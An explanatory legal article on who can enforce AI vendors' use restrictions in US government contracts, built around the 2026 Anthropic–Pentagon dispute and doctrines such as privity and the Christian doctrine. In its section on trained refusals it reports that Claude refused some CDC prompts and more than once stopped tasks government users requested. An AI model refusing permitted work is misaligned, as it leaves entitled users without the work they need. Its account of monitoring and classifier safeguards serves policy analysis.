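# Who can enforce safety restrictions in government AI contracts

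## Use restrictions and the basic rules for suing a government customer

Governments buy much of their advanced artificial intelligence from private companies. The main product is the large language model, a system that learns patterns from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software, sort documents and, with access to other tools, carry out tasks with little supervision. A developer may accept most uses of its model but object to a few, so some developers sell to governments on terms that forbid particular uses, such as mass surveillance of the country's own population or weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. In the United States, these terms came into public dispute in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give up two of them. The dispute raises the contract law question of who can make a government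 comply with such a term if it agrees to the term and then ignores it.

A use restriction is a contract term that bars the customer from using an AI system for a stated purpose. Chatham House, in *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), called usage restrictions on technology "extremely common", citing limits by geography, by industry and on use by children. Private companies less commonly set such limits for a state. Tech Policy Press, in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, accepted that the practice is generally legal but called it "reverse regulation" and urged caution when companies use their leverage to settle basic questions of privacy and national security.

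The Pentagon prefers an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use the system for every purpose the law allows. The choice between this term and a use restriction matters only for lawful uses that the vendor refuses to support, because the law forbids illegal uses whatever the contract provides. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, gives an example. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble those scattered records into a picture of any person's life. An any-lawful-use term permits this so far as it is legal, and Anthropic wanted a term that did not permit it.

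### Contract terms, trained refusals and monitoring software

A use restriction changes the customer's legal duties but not the software. Developers can also use technical means to prevent misuse. They can train a model to refuse certain requests, or run separate software that monitors how customers use the model, flags suspicious activity and sometimes blocks it. A trained refusal takes effect at the moment of the request, whoever makes it, but it depends on the information in the request. A prompt to summarise ten thousand messages looks much the same whether the messages came from an agency's own complaints line or from intercepted phones. A contract can allow the first use and prohibit the second, but it can't stop misuse unless someone learns of it and acts.

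A use restriction can exist in a contract without any technical means of enforcing it, as with Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic built for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the arrangements in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling on the government's later exclusion of the company. Anthropic trains its models to follow human values and intentions, and its commercial product has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has much less monitoring. The software records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot interrupt the model. The usage policy for Pentagon work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court called that policy "a purely contractual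 limit". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

In 2025, by contrast, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. No one had to allege a breach of contract to trigger the refusals, and Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit gave refusals more weight in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which upheld a parallel exclusion order. It noted that restrictions encoded in Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. The two courts' descriptions are compatible, because a trained model may refuse things that no contract mentions even though Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy on Claude Gov.

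OpenAI chose a different mix for its own Pentagon agreement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs its own "safety stack", including classifiers (programs that sort activity into permitted and suspect), and keeps security-cleared staff involved. The company expects this design to let it verify that the customer respects its limits. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, argues that enforcement in practice depends more on the technical controls a vendor can maintain after deployment than on the contract terms. Her argument is about practice, and a promise is still legally binding even if the vendor cannot police it.

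### The dispute up to the end of February 2026

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced direct awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, but the government did not promise to spend that much. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement". Such agreements are not governed by the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, and the parties negotiate most of their terms.

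The dispute began in the autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that supplies AI models to the department's three million civilian and military staff. According to the district court, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email.

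The demand became general policy on 9 January 2026 in an AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the executive branch's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

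The two sides were closer on substance than their public statements suggested. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because present models are too unreliable to run them, but he did not rule them out permanently. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he would not accept a supplier with a veto and said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

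At the end of the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products on national security grounds. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei published Anthropic's refusal on 26 February and observed that Hegseth was treating the company as a danger to national security in one threat and its product as essential to national security in the other.

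The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the exclusion. That evening OpenAI said it had reached an agreement to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models*, 2026). OpenAI listed limits close to Anthropic's two and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions, although the contract wording it published also allows use "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms, but that it did not expect a violation. Termination would end the relationship, so a vendor that wants compensation, or wants the forbidden use to stop while the contract continues, may need to go to court.

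### Breach, remedies and the government's immunity

A party breaches a contract when it fails to do what the contract requires or does what the contract forbids. The usual remedy is damages, a sum of money meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. This sum is easy to calculate for an unpaid bill but often hard to calculate for a broken use restriction, because a vendor that has received its full fee may not have lost any money from the misuse. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, with penalties for disobedience. Courts treat injunctions as exceptional in contract cases and first ask whether money would be enough.

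A person normally needs privity, a direct contractual relationship, to sue on a contract. This requirement can prevent the people with the most at stake from suing. After the National Institutes of Health terminated research grants, the researchers could not directly challenge the terminations in the Court of Federal Claims, according to a note from the law firm Bracewell (2026). Their universities had to sue instead, because they were the legal parties to the grants. The law makes an exception for some third-party beneficiaries, who are outsiders the contracting parties intended to benefit.

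Sovereign immunity is a further obstacle to suing a government customer. As the Federal Circuit repeated in *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. US* (2026), quoting the Supreme Court, "The United States is immune from suit unless it unequivocally consents". Congress gives that consent by statute and can limit it to one type of claim, in one court, for one remedy.

The Tucker Act (*Claims against United States generally* in the U.S. Code) is the main law by which the United States consents to be sued over its contracts. It lets the Court of Federal Claims hear claims founded on "any express or implied contract with the United States" and waives immunity from certain suits for money damages. Only the United States can be a defendant in that court, as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney notes in *Contract and Grant Terminations* (2025). A software developer with a grievance against both an agency and the company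 that resold its product could not sue both there.

The remedy a claimant asks for can decide a case before any court settles who was right. In 2025 the Department of Education terminated several grants. A district court temporarily blocked the terminations because it thought they were probably unlawful, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold. The challengers had relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets federal courts set aside unlawful agency action. According to PubKGroup's *Supreme Court Says Suits Challenging the Termination of a Grant*, the Court reasoned that the Act's consent to suit does not extend to enforcing "a contractual obligation to pay money", so the case should have gone to the Court of Federal Claims. Jenner & Block's *Grant Terminations and Court of Federal Claims Litigation* cautions that this was a brief, expedited decision at a preliminary stage.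 The decision also concerned money, and a vendor asking a court to stop a forbidden use of its software would not be asking for payment, so the decision does not by itself settle which court should hear that request.

### Three questions and an invented example

Whether a restriction binds the agency, who may sue to enforce it, and what a court can order are separate questions. Readers can easily mistake a confident answer to one for an answer to the others. A hypothetical example helps distinguish them.

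Suppose that a federal agency pays $12 million a year for a language model through a reseller, a company that holds the government contract and supplies another company's model under it. The developer's licence forbids bulk monitoring of residents' messages. The agency uses the model for such monitoring for three months and pays the $3 million due for that period on time.

The developer wrote the licence and the reseller accepted it, but the agency's own duties come from its contract with the reseller. The restriction therefore binds the agency only if that contract includes it and federal purchasing rules allow it. The same uncertainty exists in the real dispute. The district court said the Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to the usage policy, and Michael, in his memorandum on Anthropic, referred to terms of service in the company's contract with a prime contractor.

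Even if the restriction binds the agency, only the reseller has privity with the government. The developer, which wanted the restriction, has privity only with the reseller. The residents, who suffered the intrusion, have privity with neither the reseller nor the government.

Even the right claimant in the right court may not get a useful remedy. The Court of Federal Claims can award money, but the reseller has already been paid its $3 million and would struggle to show a loss. The residents would presumably care far more about an order to stop the monitoring, and the Tucker Act's consent to damages suits does not give the court a general power to issue one. Tillipman notes that under ordinary federal contracts, a contractor in a dispute must typically keep performing and seek relief later, usually in money. By then, the three months would be long past.

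A negative answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A restriction that no court will enforce by injunction may still be valid, and may give a vendor grounds to end the deal. A resident with no claim under the contract may have a good one under a statute or the Constitution. Even a claimant with every legal point in its favour may prefer not to sue. The reseller, for example, has the most direct route to court but could lose a $12 million renewal by suing.

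## Which contract governs and who is a party to it

A developer's usage policy binds a federal agency only if it is part of a contract the government has made. Usually the policy is incorporated by reference, which means the contract names the policy, or a licence containing it, and makes it part of the deal without reprinting it. Whether this happens depends largely on how the agency buys the software, because each purchasing route starts from a different set of terms.

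### How agencies buy AI

In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman describes the five most common routes. She says contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, and how much they can restrict it depends on the route and on what the parties negotiate.

Agencies most often buy AI through a commercial purchase under Part 12 of the FAR. Part 12 lets agencies buy what private customers already buy, on terms those customers accept, and limits an agency's power to demand more than is customary in the market. The vendor's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy, are therefore the starting point. An agency can ask for wider rights, but the vendor has to agree and will often want something in return. If the agency accepts the standard terms unchanged, the policy's use restrictions apply unless a mandatory federal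 clause overrides them.

Many agencies get AI, such as Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini, as an addition to software they already license. The existing agreement covers the new feature, so its restrictions normally apply to the AI too. Because an agency that wants different terms for the AI has to reopen the whole enterprise deal, the vendor's commercial terms usually stay in place. A separate AI policy that the vendor wrote later is harder to enforce, because the agency may never have agreed to it.

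An agency can also order through a schedule of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. A schedule is a long-running contract in which GSA settles prices and terms with a supplier so that other agencies can order without negotiating from the beginning. The ordering agency inherits GSA's terms and has limited authority to change them. According to Tillipman, if the schedule contract includes the vendor's usage policy, an individual agency generally cannot override it. GSA and the vendor may therefore negotiate a use restriction years before the agency that will use the software places its order.

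A negotiated purchase under FAR Part 15 gives the agency much more freedom to shape the contract. The agency usually starts with its own solicitation, and the two sides can then write specific terms on usage rights, data and oversight. The vendor's policy becomes part of the contract only if the vendor persuades the agency to include it. Tillipman says agencies often avoid Part 15 for fast-moving AI purchases because it is slow and requires a lot of procedure.

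No regulation sets default terms for other transaction agreements, such as Anthropic's with the Pentagon, so the agency can negotiate for broad rights and the vendor for restrictions. The agreement may also set its own procedure for disputes.

The routes differ most when neither side mentions forbidden uses. Under a commercial purchase, an add-on or a schedule order, the vendor's policy will probably apply because it came with the standard terms. Under a Part 15 contract or an other transaction agreement, the agency can probably use the model for any lawful purpose. These defaults apply only if neither side insists on something else. Hegseth's any-lawful-use order covers every Pentagon contract for AI services, including those that would otherwise start from the vendor's own terms.

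### Vendors that sell through another company

When a developer sells through another company, a use restriction in the contract between the two does not automatically appear in that company's contract with the government. A reseller typically passes on a recognisable product with the developer's licence. An integrator builds the model into its own larger system, which the agency may buy on the integrator's terms.

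Claude reached the military partly through an integrator. Belfiore reported in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (2026) that the data-analysis company Palantir had built Claude into Maven, its platform for the American military. The district court found that the platform partners had accepted Anthropic's usage policy. This shows that the partners owed Anthropic a duty, but not that the Pentagon owed one to the partners.

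Anthropic had a direct agreement with the Pentagon but was not a party to other contracts for its models. A promise in the direct agreement would not necessarily cover use through a partner's platform, so before complaining about a particular use, Anthropic would have had to work out which contract that use fell under.

An integrator may also have little reason to defend a supplier's restriction. In October 2026 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said of Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon that "It's already been replaced" and that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar's employer is a military contractor with an interest in describing the transition as smooth, but Maven does now run without Claude. Palantir was therefore able to keep its platform in service after the government's dispute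 with the developer of one component.

### *Avue Technologies v. HHS*

Avue Technologies, whose software automates administrative and personnel work, spent more than six years trying to enforce its licence against a federal agency that had bought through a reseller. Many AI sales have the same contract structure, though Avue's case did not involve AI.

According to Judge Stark's opinion for the Federal Circuit in *Avue Technologies Corporation v. HHS* (2024), Avue sold annual software subscriptions to federal agencies through Carahsoft, a reseller with a GSA schedule contract. In 2012 GSA and Carahsoft amended that contract to add Avue's software and incorporate its licence. This is standard practice when GSA adds software to a schedule, according to National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Opens the Door for Software Companies Selling Through Resellers* (2024). The attached licence was an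 unsigned template with a blank for the client's name, but it stated that nobody needed to sign it if a government contract incorporated it.

In September 2015, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), ordered a one-year subscription with four optional further years. According to Whitcomb Law's *Avue v. HHS*, Carahsoft's quotation made the order conditional on the FDA accepting Avue's licence, but the FDA's contracting officer, the official with authority to make and manage its contracts, later said that the licence would not be part of the contract. The FDA and Avue therefore disagreed about whether the licence applied to the order, even though GSA had already put the licence into the schedule contract.

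A year later Avue learned from an anonymous text message that the FDA did not plan to renew. It examined the agency's account activity and accused the FDA of violating the licence, alleging that staff had downloaded more than 5,700 proprietary documents, then edited them and moved them to a new platform after the subscription ended. In March 2018, according to an earlier article in National Law Review, Avue submitted a claim for over $41 million directly to the FDA.

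The FDA's contracting officer replied that the agency's contract was with Carahsoft, and that Avue could ask Carahsoft to bring a claim on its behalf. Carahsoft did not sponsor the claim, and in January 2019 Avue went alone to the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal that hears contract disputes with civilian agencies. Avue relied on the Contract Disputes Act, which sets the claim procedure for most federal procurement contracts. Only a "contractor" can bring a claim under the Act, which defines the term as a party to a federal government contract other than the government.

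In 2022 the board dismissed the case without deciding whether Avue had a contract with the government. The board reasoned that even if the licence was such a contract, it was not a procurement contract, because the government had not acquired anything directly from Avue. The Contract Disputes Act therefore did not apply, and the board had no power to hear the claim.

The Federal Circuit set that dismissal aside in March 2024. It held that a claimant needs only a non-frivolous allegation of a contract with the government at the outset, and must prove the contract exists later, as part of the merits. The claimant must allege, in substance, an offer, an acceptance, consideration (something of value given in exchange) and an official with authority to bind the United States.

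The court also found that the board had considered too few of the documents. Avue had argued, among other things, that its rights came from the licence in combination with Carahsoft's schedule contract or the FDA's order. The government conceded that both of those were procurement contracts, but maintained that they were contracts with Carahsoft. The court declined to decide whether Avue had enforceable rights under them and sent the case back to the board.

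Some commentators saw this as good news for developers. The law firm Wiley's *CAFC Releases Decision Addressing CBCA's Jurisdiction over Software Developers* (2024) described the Act as "not necessarily a dead end" for developers who sell through resellers, and suggested that their allegations might be stronger if the government contract incorporated parts of the developer's licence.

Avue lost again on 1 July 2024. According to Jenner & Block's *Government Contracts Legal Round-Up* (2024), the board rejected the government's argument that the licence was not a contract at all, because earlier decisions had recognised that software licences can form contracts and that the government can violate them. But the board did not consider this licence a procurement contract, because the FDA had paid Carahsoft and had only "conditional permission" from Avue to use the software.

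The board also rejected Avue's argument that it had privity through Carahsoft's contract. Neither GSA's contract nor the FDA's order named Avue as the contractor, and Avue had never signed a contract with the government. A supplier can sometimes have privity if the company buying from it was acting as the government's purchasing agent, but Avue had not shown that Carahsoft was. The board dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction and, in the alternative, rejected it on the merits. The alternative ruling matters because the Federal Circuit had already held that Avue's allegations were enough for jurisdiction.

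Whitcomb Law's undated account treats the July 2024 ruling as the final decision and mentions no appeal. The answer on privity therefore rests only on the board's authority, whereas the Federal Circuit's opinion settles what a developer must allege. A later court could disagree with the board on privity, particularly if an agency had dealt with the developer more directly than the FDA dealt with Avue.

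### Whether the developer in the example can sue

In the invented example of the agency that monitors residents' messages, suppose first that the reseller's government contract incorporates the developer's licence. After *Avue*, the developer could probably get past an early motion to dismiss by alleging that it has rights under that contract. It would probably still lose, because the agency pays the reseller, the contract names the reseller, and no official has signed anything with the developer. Writing the restriction into the government contract helps bind the agency, but it does not make the developer a party.

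The reseller is a party to the government contract, so it can bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act if the agency breaches a restriction incorporated into that contract. If the licence never became part of the contract, the reseller has no promise from the agency to enforce. The developer might then have a claim against the reseller, if the reseller had promised to pass the restriction on to the agency and failed to do so. The developer might recover some money that way, but the claim would not oblige the agency to follow the restriction.

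Wiley lists other claims the developer might bring, including a breach of contract action under the Tucker Act and a copyright claim. Both avoid the Contract Disputes Act's requirement of a procurement contract. Under the Tucker Act, the developer would still have to prove that it had a contract with the United States, and in the example only the reseller accepted the developer's licence. Copyright suits a complaint about monitoring less well than it suited Avue's complaint about copied documents, because an agency that sends residents' messages to a model on the developer's servers may never copy anything the developer owns.

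### How a reseller sponsors a claim

A developer can use the reseller's privity through a sponsored claim, which the reseller submits to the government in its own name and on the developer's behalf. The FDA's contracting officer suggested this option to Avue. The developer often supplies the evidence and legal argument, since it knows its own licence and can best say what the breach cost it.

The board allowed one such claim to go ahead in *immixTechnology, Inc. v. Department of the Interior* (Zischkau, 2018). The reseller immixTechnology had supplied Software AG's software to the Small Business Administration through an order that the Department of the Interior placed under a GSA schedule. On behalf of Software AG's government subsidiary, immix alleged that the Small Business Administration had used more licences than it had bought and had run the software on servers and systems that the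 licences did not cover. Nobody disputed immix's standing to bring the claim, whereas Avue had spent years trying to establish its own.

The government also argued that the claim was really about copyright infringement, which the board could not hear, and that the Copyright Act displaced any contract claim. The board disagreed because the Act displaces equivalent rights under state law but does not displace rights under other federal statutes, such as the Contract Disputes Act. A developer's reseller can therefore treat use beyond the licence as a breach of contract even if the same conduct might also infringe copyright.

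The other objection was that the wrong official had decided the claim. Under the FAR rule the board applied, an ordering agency's contracting officer could decide disputes about an order but had to refer disputes about the meaning of the schedule contract to GSA. The board found that the disputed points, such as the number of licences and whether they counted processors or processor cores, depended on a modification to the order. The schedule contract did not address them, so the Interior Department's officer was entitled to decide the claim. The ruling let the claim proceed but did not decide whether the agency had breached the licence.

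Where a use restriction appears could matter in the same way. If the ban on bulk monitoring were in the reseller's schedule contract and the agency disputed what "bulk" meant, the question would go to GSA under that rule. If the reseller had written the ban into the agency's own order, the agency's officer could decide it. Both immix and Avue submitted a second claim to GSA as a precaution.

Sponsorship also needs a willing reseller. Wiley's *Board of Contract Appeals Holds That Software Licensor Who Delivered Software* advises vendors to consider whether their reseller agreements "permit or require" sponsored claims. If the agreement only permits sponsorship, the reseller in the example can decline in order to protect its $12 million renewal. If the agreement requires sponsorship, refusing would be a breach, and the developer could sue the reseller without the government's consent.

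## Whether regulations add terms or override the restriction

A reseller that sues over a breach must first prove that the restriction was in force, and the signed contract is not always enough to prove that. Federal regulations can add terms that the parties left out and give some terms priority over others. A contract might therefore permit any lawful use without saying so, or contain a use restriction that has no effect.

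### The Fort Polk housing project

Courts add missing terms to federal contracts under the Christian doctrine, which began with a dispute over army housing. In 1957 the Army Corps of Engineers contracted for 2,000 homes at Fort Polk, Louisiana, for $32.9 million. The winning bidder, G. L. Christian and Associates, passed the whole job to two construction companies. The Army then decided to deactivate the base, and the Corps cancelled the contract in February 1958, when about 2% of the work was done. The construction companies and their subcontractors claimed $5.2 million. They sued in Christian's name because they had no direct contract with the government.

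The government agreed to cover the contractors' reasonable expenses but not the profit they had expected from the rest of the project. A party that ends a contract without justification normally owes that profit as damages. Agencies avoid paying it by including a termination-for-convenience clause, which lets them end a contract early and pay for the work done but not for lost profit. The Fort Polk contract did not include that clause.

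In *G. L. Christian and Associates v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims read a termination-for-convenience clause into a construction contract that had omitted it, and refused to award the expected profit. Military purchasing regulations required the clause in fixed-price construction contracts above $1,000, and they had the force of law because the military had issued them under authority from Congress. The court also called the refusal to pay unearned profit "a deeply ingrained strand of public procurement policy" and traced it to the First World War. It thought the construction companies probably knew of the policy. The contract papers mentioned termination for convenience four times, although they did not include the clause.

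In *G. L. Christian and Associates v. United States* (1963), the losing side asked for a rehearing and argued that a regulation could not put a clause into a contract. The Court of Claims rejected this in its second opinion, because otherwise "lesser officials" could evade policies that their superiors had made mandatory, as could a contracting officer and a contractor acting together. The court thought it fair to expect companies that deal with the government to look up its published rules.

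The court also limited the doctrine in its second opinion. The Secretary of Defense, or an official with delegated authority, could have approved a contract without the clause, but the court found no proof that anyone had done so. The court was also considering only a regulation that already existed when the parties made the contract, and it noted that a later attempt by the government to change an existing agreement would "raise wholly different problems".

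### The modern test

The Federal Circuit now hears appeals in federal contract cases, and it treats the Court of Claims' decisions as binding. In *General Engineering & Mach. Works v. O'Keefe* (1993), it held that the doctrine covers a mandatory clause only if the clause expresses a significant or deeply ingrained strand of public procurement policy.

The Navy had hired General Engineering to supply labour and materials to a test facility in San Francisco. The regulations required contracts of this type to include a payment clause that allowed a separate charge for handling materials only if the contractor excluded handling costs from its hourly rates. The contract incorporated a different payment clause and mentioned the required one only in its invoicing instructions. General Engineering charged a 15% handling fee while also counting handling costs in its general overhead, and the Navy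 didn't question this during 131 orders. After the last order, the Navy audited the account and demanded $86,775 back. The court applied the required clause and upheld the demand. A contractor can therefore work for years under one understanding of its contract and later learn that a different clause applied.

In a more recent case, the Army used a form for commercial items when it hired K-Con in 2013 to put up a laundry building and a communications shelter in Massachusetts. Neither contract mentioned the bonds that construction contractors must provide as security, but the Army refused to let work begin without them. K-Con supplied the bonds almost two years later and claimed $116,336.56 for the extra cost of the delay. In *K-Con, Inc. v. Secretary of the Army* (2018), the Federal Circuit ruled that the contracts had contained the bond clause from the start. They were plainly ambiguous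 about whether they covered construction or commercial products, and K-Con had not asked which. A federal statute made the bonds mandatory for construction, and Congress had required similar security since 1894. The clause applied even though the Army had used a commercial form, which matters for AI because agencies usually buy it as a commercial product.

A clause that a court reads into a contract can also replace one the parties wrote. In *S.J. Amoroso Construction Co. v. United States* (1993), the Army Corps of Engineers had used the wrong version of a clause requiring American materials instead of the stricter version for construction work. The contractor sought $363,250 for testing steel and replacing the pieces that failed the stricter version. It argued that officials had chosen the printed clause deliberately, so no clause was missing for the court to add. The Federal Circuit held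 that intention was irrelevant and applied the construction version.

Judge Plager agreed with the result in *Amoroso* but thought ordinary contract law was enough to reach it. He objected that the test for "ingrained" policy could be "tied to anything or nothing", and that it let the government discover new contract rights after the work was over. Contractors would eventually charge more to cover the risk, or stop selling to the government. His criticism applies with some force to AI, because a vendor can cover the risk of an unexpected bond by raising its price, but not the risk of having to support a use it refuses on principle.

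### Whether an any-lawful-use term could be read in

A Pentagon contract for a model might contain the vendor's use restriction but no any-lawful-use term. If a court read that term into the contract, it could displace the restriction, much as the correct materials clause displaced the printed one in *Amoroso*. The Pentagon's best argument for reading the term in is Secretary Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026. An official who signed a contract with a use restriction after that date would seem to be undoing a superior's policy, which the Court of Claims wanted to prevent subordinates from doing.

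But the memo is weak authority for adding a contract term. Hegseth addressed it to the department's senior leaders and commanders, not to vendors, and he ordered standard contract language without supplying the wording. LexBlog reported early in 2026 that the department had not yet released that language. The regulation in *Christian* required officials to use a particular clause and set out its full text, so the court knew what to add. A court asked to enforce Hegseth's policy this way would have to write the clause itself, including any exceptions.

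The form of the policy matters less than who had authority to issue it and what it required. The government could argue that a memo can sometimes have the force of law, because the Court of Claims, in its second *Christian* opinion, pointed to statutes that let defence secretaries adopt both directives and regulations on procurement. But this memo looks like an instruction to create a mandatory clause later.

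It would also be hard to show that any-lawful-use language is ingrained policy. The policies in the earlier cases had decades of history, whereas Hegseth's demand dates from 2026 and contradicts previous practice, since vendors have routinely restricted how agencies use commercial software. The government could reply that a policy can be either "significant" or deeply ingrained to meet the test, and that a direct order from the Secretary is significant, but no case described here relied on a policy so new.

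A looser rule may apply to less important mandatory clauses. According to Cohen Seglias' *Christian Doctrine*, courts have also read such clauses into contracts if the drafters did not write them to protect the party asking for them. That rule would not help the Pentagon, because an any-lawful-use term exists for the government's benefit.

The argument would be stronger if the department put the term into a regulation. The doctrine could then read the term into later contracts, even if officials forgot it or chose to omit it. The term still would not apply to agreements signed earlier, such as Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. Hegseth's deadline for the new language passed in July 2026. In October the department issued guidance on AI purchases, but for a different purpose. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the guidance supported President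 Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

#### Clauses issued as deviations

The Pentagon could also issue the term as a deviation, an authorised departure from the normal regulations. A class deviation covers a whole category of contracts. Much of the current rulebook consists of class deviations because the government is rewriting the FAR. According to Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, the Pentagon adopted the new FAR and its own revised supplement by class deviation from 1 February 2026, and left public comment and formal rulemaking for later. Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'* describes the changes to the supplement as technically temporary exceptions, which the department posts online as memos. Such exceptions can last a long time. For example, the Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation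 Part 27*, which covers patents, data and copyrights, stays in force until the department rescinds it or writes it into the regulations.

If an official omitted a clause that existed only in a deviation, a vendor could argue that the clause lacked the force of law because the department had not yet completed the rulemaking. The government could answer that senior officials with the right authority had issued and published it. The *Christian* court accepted that an authorised deviation could have removed the termination clause, but it did not consider whether a deviation could create a clause for courts to read in. The FAR rewrite may also make some clauses optional, and courts would then no longer read them into new contracts under the *Christian* doctrine.

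#### Agreements outside the FAR

The doctrine applies only if a rule covers the agreement. At Fort Polk, a bank loan paid for construction, so the Court of Claims first had to decide whether military purchasing regulations covered the project. It decided that they did, because public money would eventually repay the loan.

An other transaction agreement falls outside the FAR, so a clause that only the FAR requires is not mandatory in it. If the Pentagon wants any-lawful-use language in such an agreement, it has to negotiate for it, as it tried to do with Anthropic. Hegseth ordered the language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". Even if he meant to include prototype agreements such as Anthropic's, his order would direct officials to demand the term but would not add it to an agreement already signed without it.

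### A safety clause required by Congress

The doctrine might also work against an agency. Suppose Congress required every federal AI contract to ban bulk monitoring of residents' messages, and the agency in the invented example left the ban out. A court would probably read the ban into the contract. The contractors lost in *Christian*, *General Engineering*, *K-Con* and *Amoroso*, but the courts' reasoning does not depend on which side benefits. The Court of Claims wanted to protect "dominant legislative policy" from officials who ignored it, and an agency that left out the required ban would be ignoring such a policy.

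Courts have read missing clauses into contracts when those clauses protect parties other than the government. The Federal Circuit noted in *K-Con* that payment bonds protect subcontractors and suppliers, who cannot claim a security interest in government property if a contractor fails to pay them. It also cited *Chris Berg, Inc. v. United States* (1970), in which the Court of Claims read in a clause on mistaken bids because it protected bidders. A ban on monitoring would protect residents, so a reseller that asked a court to apply the ban might also be able to use the looser rule that Cohen Seglias describes. But the limits of that rule are unclear, because the firm supports it with *Chris Berg*, where the clause protected companies like the one that sued.

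Congress would have to require contracts to include the ban, not merely declare that it disapproved of monitoring. In *K-Con*, the words "must" and "shall" made the bonds mandatory even though an official could lower the amount. Congress could similarly let agencies adjust details of a safety clause without making the clause optional. A new statute would have no history to show that its policy was deeply ingrained. In *Amoroso*, the Federal Circuit thought the statute alone was enough evidence of this, but that statute dated from 1933. Courts might still give weight to a recent command from Congress.

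A safety clause that appeared only in regulations would be easier to remove than one required by statute. Senior officials can authorise deviations from a regulation, and Hegseth's January memo created a "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive non-statutory requirements in order to speed up the Department of War's use of AI. The board could apparently waive a safety clause that the department had created itself, but it could not waive one that Congress had required.

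### How federal contracts rank conflicting terms

The Christian doctrine deals with missing terms. More often, an AI contract will contain both the vendor's licence and a federal clause, and the question is which prevails. An agency that buys commercial software accepts the vendor's standard licence only so far as it is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. Some standard terms fail that test, such as a promise to cover a vendor's losses without limit, which could commit the agency to spending money that Congress has not approved, but a use restriction creates no such debt.

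The FAR's standard clause for commercial contracts also sets an order of precedence for inconsistent terms. The schedule of supplies and services, which describes what the agency is buying, comes first. The vendor's software licence ranks lower, as an addendum to the contract.

The ranking matters only if the terms conflict. In the invented example, the schedule might describe software for sorting complaints sent to the agency, while the attached licence forbids bulk monitoring of residents' messages. The agency can comply with both, so the restriction stands. If the schedule instead provides the software "for any lawful purpose", the agency can argue that the schedule permits lawful monitoring and overrides the licence. The reseller could reply that the licence merely defines the product the agency agreed to buy. The reseller would have a much safer case if the restriction were in the schedule.

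### GSA's AI clause

On 6 March 2026, a week after Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion, GSA released a draft clause that would have settled such conflicts in the government's favour. Contracting officers would have had to insert clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in every GSA contract for AI capabilities. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing to produce results because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though the vendor would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights. A vendor would apparently have had to switch off separate software that enforced its policies, but could have left in place some refusals that came from training.

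The draft put the new clause at the top of the order of precedence by treating it as part of the schedule of supplies and services. It also stated that the clause would prevail over any conflicting policy or commercial agreement of the contractor or its AI supplier. The clause would therefore have overridden a ban on bulk monitoring in the developer's licence wherever the monitoring was lawful.

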